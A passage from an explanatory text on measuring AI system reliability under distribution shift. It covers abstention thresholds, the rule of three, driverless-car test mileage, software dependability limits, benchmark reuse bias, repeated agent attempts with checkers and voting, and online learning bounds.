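The results for individual models are also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 20% of the time with two links and 53% with four. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the study is weak evidence about current agents.

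Mittal's projections for practical work are unusable. Mittal says that they come from raising an average per-step success rate of 0.61 to the power of the number of steps. That gives about 0.02 for eight steps, but the published figure is 0.42. For 100 steps it gives practically zero, but the published figure is 0.24. No single per-step rate could produce both published figures, because the first requires a rate of about 0.90 and the second about 0.986. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models might produce such a slow decline, but Mittal does not describe doing that.

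### Letting the system decline to answer

A system that makes too many errors overall may still be accurate enough on some cases. With abstention, it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. A higher threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system answers.

Suppose the invoice program makes 50 errors in 1,000 entries, and the company groups the entries by the program's confidence.

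| Confidence | Entries | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Below 0.90 | 150 | 37 | 25% |

With a threshold of 0.90, the program covers 85% of the invoices and gets 1.5% of those wrong. That average is below the 2% limit for a $2 review and a $100 error, but the middle group has an error rate of 4%, so checking it is worthwhile. If clerks catch every error in the entries they check, a threshold of 0.90 costs $300 in review and $1,300 in errors. A threshold of 0.99 costs $800 in review and $300 in errors, a saving of $500. The limit should apply to the least confident cases that the program still answers, not to the average of everything it answers.

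These error rates hold only for invoices like those the company used to measure them. The program learned to estimate its confidence from its training data, so distribution shift can make the confidence wrong along with the answer. Suppose a new supplier prints the order number where other suppliers print the total. The program may enter the order number as the total with a confidence of 0.995, because a number in that position had always been the total. Coverage stays the same, and the company cannot tell from the program's output that its most confident answers now include many errors.

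The hair-colour networks made the same kind of confident mistake about blond men. Shift can also lower confidence, and then the program passes more work to the clerks, which the company at least notices. A threshold chosen in the source domain therefore protects least where the system is confidently wrong, and the company can find these errors only by checking some of the confident answers.

A team can also decide in advance which cases to withhold from the system, without relying on the system's confidence. The company could send every invoice from a new supplier to a clerk until it has checked enough of them. For agents, the team can withhold cases by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. With a gap that wide, a limit for each type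 of task makes more sense than one limit for the agent.

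## Testing in the new domain: how many trials, and which

Suppose the invoice company opens an office abroad and decides that at most 1 in 1,000 unchecked entries there may be wrong. It tests its program on 500 of the new office's invoices and finds no errors. That is encouraging, but a program that gets 1 in 200 invoices wrong would have an 8% chance of making no errors on 500.

### The rule of three

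If a system fails on a share p of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n clean trials, the upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company's 500 clean invoices show only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 clean trials.

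If one trial fails, the company calculates the chance of at most one failure, which is about (1 + np)e^(−np). This chance drops to 5% when np is about 4.74, so the company needs about 4,740 trials in total. If two trials fail, it needs about 6,300.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A program that gets 1 in 3,000 invoices wrong has a third of the error rate the company allows, but only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the test instead allows one error in 4,740 trials, the program's chance of passing rises to 53%.

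The company must choose its plan before it starts. Suppose it runs 3,000 trials, finds one error, and only then decides to continue to 4,740. A program with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The team can measure the retinal screener's miss rate only on patients who have the disease. Finding 50 such patients at the community clinic would take about 2,500 full examinations. If the screener misses at most five of the 50, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 20% of patients with the disease. If its true miss rate is 10%, as it was at the hospital, it has a 62% chance of missing five or fewer.

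### How many miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

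This distance is a minimum, because even a good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. The table gives the distances for more demanding questions and for less severe events.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
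| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the distance for deaths. The human rate would probably change in that time, as it did between 1994, when it was 1.73, and 2013.

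Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. At the human rate, we would expect 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommend using other methods, such as simulation, alongside test driving. They also recommend pilot studies with regulations that change as records from cars in service accumulate.

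### Very low failure rates

Some requirements are far stricter. A common one for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this a reasonable aim, because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they argue that testing cannot show that complex software meets it.

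An observer with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Developers can repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement, but the gains tend to shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system repaired in this way. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*,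 also concluded that models that extrapolate this improvement do not avoid the need for excessive testing.

One reply is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. In the simplest form of Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier evidence counts as extra clean trials. If the invoice company's experience counts as 2,000 clean trials, another 1,000 bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000. But trials at the old office count for that much only if the new office's invoices are similar, which is uncertain. Experience with other systems counts for even less. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next system falls short is still 1 in 12.

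The earlier evidence may also be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the premise that claims about reliability are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, and nothing limits how bad the system could be, it might fail every time. Allowing for that possibility, the overall chance of failure on the next use could be as high as about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

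Testers can also reduce the number of trials by counting less severe events. Crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths on American roads, so a test fleet can measure their rate much sooner. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, the testers must assume that the fleet's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill, their death rate would be 50% higher. Testers can partly check this assumption by recording speeds and injuries, but they cannot fully check it without observing deaths.

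These replies reduce the number of trials needed but don't remove the limit. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator is realistic and the program that judges the results is correct, rather than whether there are enough trials.

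### Random trials and hard trials

To estimate an error rate, a team should draw its trials at random from the cases the system will receive. A random sample can miss rare faults, so a team trying to find faults should test the cases where it expects them. Suppose the invoice program misreads negative amounts, which appear on 1 in 2,000 invoices. A random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 61% chance of containing no negative amounts, but a tester who suspects the problem can find it by trying a few credit notes.

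The results of the two kinds of test should not be averaged together. Suppose the company tests 1,000 random invoices and finds 19 errors, then tests 200 faded or handwritten ones and finds 60. The random sample gives an error rate of 1.9%. Pooling all 1,200 gives 6.6%, but that figure depends on how many hard invoices the company chose to include, so it doesn't estimate the error rate for invoices in general.

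Pooling can also make a system look better than it is. If developers repair the faults that the hard cases revealed and then add those cases to the random sample as clean trials, the measured error rate falls even though the program handles other invoices just as it did before. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to debug it, not to measure its dependability.

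A team can combine the groups' error rates into an overall rate if it knows how common each group is and samples at random within each. If 3% of invoices are faded or handwritten and the system gets 30% of those wrong, but only 1% of the rest, the overall error rate is 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.9%. This method is useful when a rare group accounts for most of the cost, as the large invoices did, because the team can test many of them without distorting the overall rate.

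### Testing again on the same cases

Suppose a program makes 12 errors in a test of 3,000 random invoices. The developers study the errors, change the program and run the same test again, and it makes none. The rule of three, which would put the error rate below 1 in 1,000, doesn't apply to the second result, because the developers chose the changes to make the program succeed on these invoices. If the changes work only for the 12 invoices, the error rate on new ones is still about 0.4%. It could be higher, because a repair can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long period of further use without a failure.

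Developers who pick the version with the best score can overestimate its accuracy, even if they never look at individual errors. Suppose they test 20 versions of the screener on the same 400 photographs, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance makes each score vary by about 1.5 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average, and the best of 100 about 93.8%. On fresh photographs, the winner will average 90%. Versions of the same program usually share many errors, which makes the overestimate smaller.

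Developers who use each score to build the next version can add much more bias. In an extreme example, 101 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin.

1. The developer tests all 101 programs. Their scores differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average, and the best one scores about 54%.
2. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%. The average score is now about 51.3%.
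3. The developer builds a new program that gives the majority answer of the 101. With each vote right about 51.3% of the time on the test questions, the majority is right about 60% of the time.

The new program is still right only half the time on fresh questions. The developer got the 10-point improvement using only 101 scores, without seeing any answers or learning anything about the subject. Although real developers don't combine coin tosses, they also keep the changes that raise a score and discard the others.

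The simplest remedy is to use fresh cases for every test that will support a decision. When right answers are hard to get, a team can instead limit what the developers learn from a reserved set. Suppose the company keeps 5,300 randomly chosen invoices that the developers never see. The developers may submit up to ten versions, and they are told only whether each version got every invoice right. They must stop once a version passes.

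A version with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is at most 5%. This holds even though the developers design each version after hearing the previous one's result. Every result before they stop is "fail", so they can't use the results to tailor a version to the reserved invoices. The company pays for 5,300 labelled invoices instead of 3,000 and can test up to ten versions.

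### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Agents add another difficulty, because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from March 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

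The researchers used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, for example by changing a booking. They included only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents' accuracy rose and their confidence matched their results better. Errors in the answer key had made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

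Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's tool calls. They changed the format of the data, for instance by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

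From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What it measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by ordinary accuracy | High for faults and formats; very uneven for reworded instructions |
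| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not clearly on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The score therefore measures consistency separately from ability. An agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails on any task 40% of the time, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

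Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups in the table, improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Many agents could solve a task at least once in several runs (pass@k) but not every time (pass^k). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and therefore vary more between runs.

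Stated confidence was a poor basis for deciding which results to check. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only high-confidence answers worked no better than accepting answers at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that plans to let an agent decline uncertain tasks should therefore test whether the agent's confidence predicts its success on those tasks.

The high scores for coping with faults may come from a much milder test than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran this way, the agent received an error only when all three retries failed, which is about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

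The sample sizes also limit what can be concluded from the study about any one agent. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. The 26 airline tasks give 130 runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent samples of airline work. An agent that never failed on 26 randomly chosen tasks could, at the same confidence level, fail on up to 11% of such tasks. Chance also affects the consistency score. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average with five runs, although its long-run score would be zero.

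Rabanser and colleagues name further limits. They used one scaffold for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where they could, but left reasoning models at their providers' default settings. Agents may be less consistent at higher temperatures, which sometimes give better accuracy.

The study did not test several conditions that often change in practice, including major database changes, new versions of software interfaces and documents with new layouts. The researchers excluded deliberate attacks, and left sessions lasting hours or days and groups of cooperating agents to future work. They also designed the changes in wording and format to preserve each task's meaning, so the right answer stayed the same. The study therefore did not test concept shift, such as an airline changing its refund policy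 so that the agent should now refuse a request it used to approve.

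## Allowing several attempts at each task

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, many agents solved a task in some runs but not in others, so a second attempt would sometimes have succeeded where the first had failed. Extra attempts are useful if failures vary from run to run and somebody can recognise a success, but neither is certain in a new domain.

### Success at least once, and success every time

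If an agent attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for programs that write code, because a programmer can run tests on several candidates and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent should handle the same request correctly every time.

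To estimate both, a team runs the agent n times on a task and counts the successes, c. It then considers every possible group of k runs and calculates the share with at least one success and the share with nothing but successes:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the runs. Four of those groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 96.7%, and 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 16.7%. Cubing the measured 60% would give 21.6% for pass^3. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky measurement raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

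The team calculates both figures for each task and then averages over tasks. Averaging first would hide the difference between an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task and one that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Same tasks solved every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

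Retrying helps only if failures vary between attempts. If a retinal screening system misses the disease in a photograph, running it again on the same photograph gives the same answer. A new photograph may help if the patient blinked during the first one, but not if the disease has a form that the training data lacked. Failures caused by such gaps in the training data are likely to be more common in an unfamiliar domain.

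### How current agents fail

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the company's records at the end of each run and failed the agent for any missing, wrong or extra change.

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 10.9% of the tasks in all 20 runs and 89.4% in at least one, so its results on most tasks varied between runs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. On the remaining tasks, its average success rate was about 36%.

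Retries can also be useless for one kind of task and valuable for another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% in all three. In another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded. Averages can hide changes in individual tasks. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others could leave pass^k unchanged, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) supplements pass^k with statistical tests that compare repeated runs of the same task under different conditions.

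A high pass@k does not mean that a business can simply retry a failed task. Li and colleagues reset the records before every run, but a shop's second attempt would start after the first had already paid a mistaken refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that both estimators require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. The shop would also have to notice the mistake. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's final message nor its individual actions reliably showed that something was wrong.

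Attempts also cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $1 and a clerk's review of it costs $2, a success costs $5 on average when 60% of attempts succeed and $60 when 5% do.

### Continuing until a checker accepts

A checker is a person, program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent keeps trying until its checker accepts an answer. Each attempt is right with probability p. The checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Rejected attempts only lead to another try, so

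share of accepted answers that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

When a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often single attempts succeed. If they succeed 60% of the time, 98.7% of accepted answers are right. If they succeed 5% of the time, as they may in a new domain, the same checker receives far more wrong answers, and only 72% of the answers it accepts are right. The screener's alarms became less reliable at the community clinic for the same reason. To restore 98.7% in the new domain, the checker would have to accept no more than about 0.07% of wrong answers.

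A limit on attempts adds a third outcome, in which the checker accepts none of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for this case. The chance of ending with a right answer after at most N attempts is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. The results for the agent that succeeds 5% of the time are as follows.

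| Attempts allowed | A right answer exists | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| No limit | 100% | 72% | 28% | 0% |

With 10 attempts, the checker lowers the agent's success rate only slightly. With 50, at least one attempt is right 92% of the time (pass@k), but the user receives a right answer only 70% of the time.

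The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept a wrong answer on every task. Suppose instead that it accepts any answer on 2% of tasks and makes no mistakes on the others. It still accepts 2% of wrong answers overall, but with unlimited attempts about 98% of the final answers are right. Iyengar found a similar pattern in the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. On most problems the tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. A team should therefore measure how often its checker accepts wrong answers on each task.

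### When another attempt does more harm than good

Tasks also differ in difficulty, and those still unsolved after several attempts are mostly the hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half its tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, with the same 2% checker. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 96% are right, compared with 83% of those accepted on the fourth and 78% on the fifth. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The agent should then stop after four attempts, even if a fifth is free.

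*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this decline among solutions collected for mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models that rechecked the same answers missed some of the errors.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the best number of attempts per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0 and 8. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero, even though the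 calculation included no penalty for extra attempts.

In the same study, several weak models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, however many attempts they were allowed, because the share of their accepted programs that were correct was lower than that rate.

### How much repeated attempts have helped

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) supplied much of the data for studying repeated attempts. It drew 10,000 answers per problem from language models and found many problems that the models solved, but only rarely. It also reported that software tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones.

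In Iyengar's reanalysis of these answers, Llama-3-8B solved competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B added only 1.6 points, because both models tended to fail on the same problems. It would have added about 5 points if their failures were independent. More recent agents also share failures. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks that none of them had solved.

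Checking an agent's repairs before submitting them can reduce the number of tasks it solves. With one attempt at each repair task, an agent solved 32.5% of them. When it submitted only the repairs that a language model rated above 50% likely to be correct, it solved 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. With more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

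Iyengar recommends planning from a pilot. A team runs the agent several times (typically 8 to 64) on tasks with known answers and records what the checker accepts. A program then compares the predicted success of different plans, such as more attempts, a second model or stricter checking. On unseen tasks from the same benchmarks, at least one version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best plan in every setting. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Most of the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but a representative pilot is still needed. A pilot in the source domain could badly overestimate how much retries help in the target domain.

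### Taking a checker to a new domain

A checker is often a learned system itself, so distribution shift can affect it as well as the agent. Weaver, a 2025 method, combines the scores of many weak checkers. When Iyengar used it to pick the best of several answers, it picked a correct one for 86% to 93% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for language models acting as judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score was about 43%, lower than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one of the judges.

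In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested transfer directly with Precog-RM, a network that predicts whether an agent's run has succeeded. The method works in three steps.

1. A text encoder turns each of the agent's actions, and each response from its environment, into a list of numbers.
2. Precog-RM combines these lists into a single point that represents the whole run.
3. For a new task, it receives four successful runs and four failed ones, and finds the average position of each group. It predicts success for a run that lies closer to the successful group.

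The table shows how often the predictor ranked a successful run above a failed run of the same task (guessing would score 0.5). The test included only unseen tasks that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The last column gives the same network's score before training, when its settings were random.

| Tested on | Trained on all three benchmarks | Trained on the other two | Untrained |
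|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BFCLv3 (using software functions) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Training on other benchmarks made the predictor worse than no training, even though it had eight labelled runs of each new task. The predictor transferred much better to a different language model. When trained on two models' runs and tested on a third's in the same benchmark, Precog-RM averaged 0.84, close to the 0.86 it reached when the training data included the third model's runs. Three benchmarks are a small sample, but a team should not assume that a predictor of success will work in a domain missing from its training data.

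Changing the agent's model can still alter a checker's error rate. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. If a weak model writes a correct program 5% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, then at those acceptance rates 22% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

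### Majority voting

A team without a checker can run the system several times and take the most common answer. If each of five attempts at a yes-or-no question has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 attempts, it is right about 98% of the time.

Taking a majority vote among several attempts helps only on questions the system usually gets right. If it has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote among 101 attempts is right only about 2% of the time. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A majority vote among many attempts gets almost all of the first half right and almost all of the second half wrong, so accuracy falls from 60% to about 50%.

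The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many different answers. It loses when more attempts agree on the same wrong answer. If the invoice program mistakes a new supplier's order number for the total, it will probably do so every time, and voting will select the wrong figure. In the mathematics experiment, voting among Llama-3-8B's answers levelled off at about 43% of problems correct, although 98% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 10,000 attempts.

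Votes among checkers also help less when the checkers make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On the GPQA science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, the majority vote added 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

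Voting also requires answers that can be compared before they take effect. Five different repairs to a program may all be correct, so a lack of agreement does not show that any of them is wrong. If five agents each send a customer a different email, any harm is done before a vote can be held.

### Recovering within a long task

An agent need not wait until the end of a task to try again. With 99% success per step, it completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time, because errors compound. Suppose it notices 90% of failed steps and repeats each of those once, with the same 99% chance of success. The success rate per step becomes

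0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.99891

and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.99891^100, or about 90%. The agent repeats fewer than one step per task on average.

Checking only at the end is far less effective. If the agent detects 90% of failed tasks and repeats the whole task once, it succeeds about 57% of the time and takes an average of 57 extra steps. It has to redo all the steps that went well, and can fail at any of them.

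The calculation for single steps assumes that a repeated step is as likely to succeed as any other. If only half of the repeats work, because the agent tends to make the same mistake again, success over 100 steps is about 58%. The agent must also notice the failed step before later steps depend on it, and be able to undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes measuring the share of required checks that run before their deadlines, separately for each type of requirement. Otherwise, hundreds of easy formatting checks could hide a failure to check the refunds. This share doesn't measure whether the checks were right.

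Some agents would find it hard to catch 90% of failures. In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan describe an agent that sent more than 55 messages to monitor a training job without noticing that it had stalled. Another saw an error report but kept waiting through 22 messages until the same report appeared again. A third wrongly took empty logs to mean that three jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

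### The best run and the typical run

ResearchGym measures how much repeated attempts can improve AI research results. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its published code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The main agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 and had three runs at each task, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per run.

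The researchers divided each score by the score of the paper's own method. Runs averaged 0.39 overall, and the best run on each task averaged 0.76. On one task, where a model must learn new image classes without forgetting old ones, accuracy averaged 31% over the three runs and reached 80% in the best.

Even the best runs were seldom good enough to be useful. The older method on that task already scored 87%. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods on its main measure. That run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the paper's own method. It was easy to identify because ResearchGym supplies a program that scores each result. A team working on an open question may not have such a program.

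More runs might have added little, because the agents kept returning to similar ideas. On the task of learning new classes, all of the more than 20 runs examined used the same basic recipe under different names. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. On two tasks, the agent completed the main experiment after receiving a short description of the paper's central idea, but still scored below the older methods. This agent seems to have had more trouble carrying out an idea than finding one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

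## Learning from feedback in the new domain

A system can improve from case to case if someone reports which of its answers were right, whereas a retry only gives it a second chance at the same task. Under strict conditions, this feedback puts an upper limit on the total number of mistakes the system will make on any sequence of cases, however different they are from the training data.

### A limit on the total number of mistakes

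Suppose the invoice company's foreign office requires a manager's signature on every invoice at or above a certain threshold. The program's developers know only that the threshold is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024. The program starts with 1,024 candidate rules, one for each possible threshold, and handles each invoice in three steps.

1. It counts how many of the remaining candidates would require a signature, and gives the majority's answer.
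2. A manager enters the right answer.
3. It discards every candidate that was wrong.

If the first invoice is for €700, the 700 candidates from €1 to €700 would require a signature and the other 324 would not, so the program answers yes. If the right answer is no, the program keeps only those 324 candidates.

This is the halving algorithm, and *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives a proof of the limit on its mistakes. The program makes a mistake only when at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong, so each mistake removes at least half of them. The right rule is never wrong, so it always remains. If the program starts with 1,024 candidates, ten mistakes leave only the right rule, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. With N candidates, the limit is log₂ N.

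The proof contains no probabilities, because online learning assumes nothing about where the cases come from, as Kakade explains in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*. Even if someone trying to fool the program chose every invoice, it would make at most ten mistakes. This bound doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, because the learner in those theorems gets no labels from the target domain.

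The limit is on the total number of mistakes, which could happen at any time. The tenth could come on the millionth invoice, if that is the first one to fall between the last two candidates. The system is therefore suitable only where a mistake would be tolerable at any time, which rules out uses where one failure would be irreversible.

The answers must also be correct, because a single wrong answer from a manager can make the algorithm permanently discard the right rule. Another version halves a candidate's voting weight after each apparent error instead of discarding it. Each mistake by the program then removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best of the 1,024 candidates disagrees with the managers' answers five times, its weight falls from 1 to 1/32, and the total can't fall below that. The program therefore makes at most 36 mistakes, where a mistake means disagreeing with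 a manager's answer.

Finally, the number of candidates must be manageable. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so its limit would be 16 billion mistakes. Much of the later theory is about finding lower limits when the candidates have a helpful structure. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, found such a limit for rules that depend on only a few of many features.

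### What target labels are worth

The halving algorithm uses no source data, but most teams have many source examples and a few target labels, so they want to know how many source examples one target label can replace.

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, derive an exchange rate for shifts in which the inputs are similar in both domains and each input has the same most likely label, but the source labels may be less reliable. For example, members of the public might have graded a million retinal photographs that specialists would grade more accurately.

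An exponent, γ, describes how much less reliable the source labels can be on hard cases. Suppose specialists grade a photograph correctly with probability 0.5 + x. The public must then grade it correctly with probability at least 0.5 + x^γ, leaving out a constant factor. If γ is 2 and specialists are right 60% of the time on a hard photograph, the public may be right only 51% of the time.

In this setting, n source examples are worth about

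n^((2β + d) / (2γβ + d))

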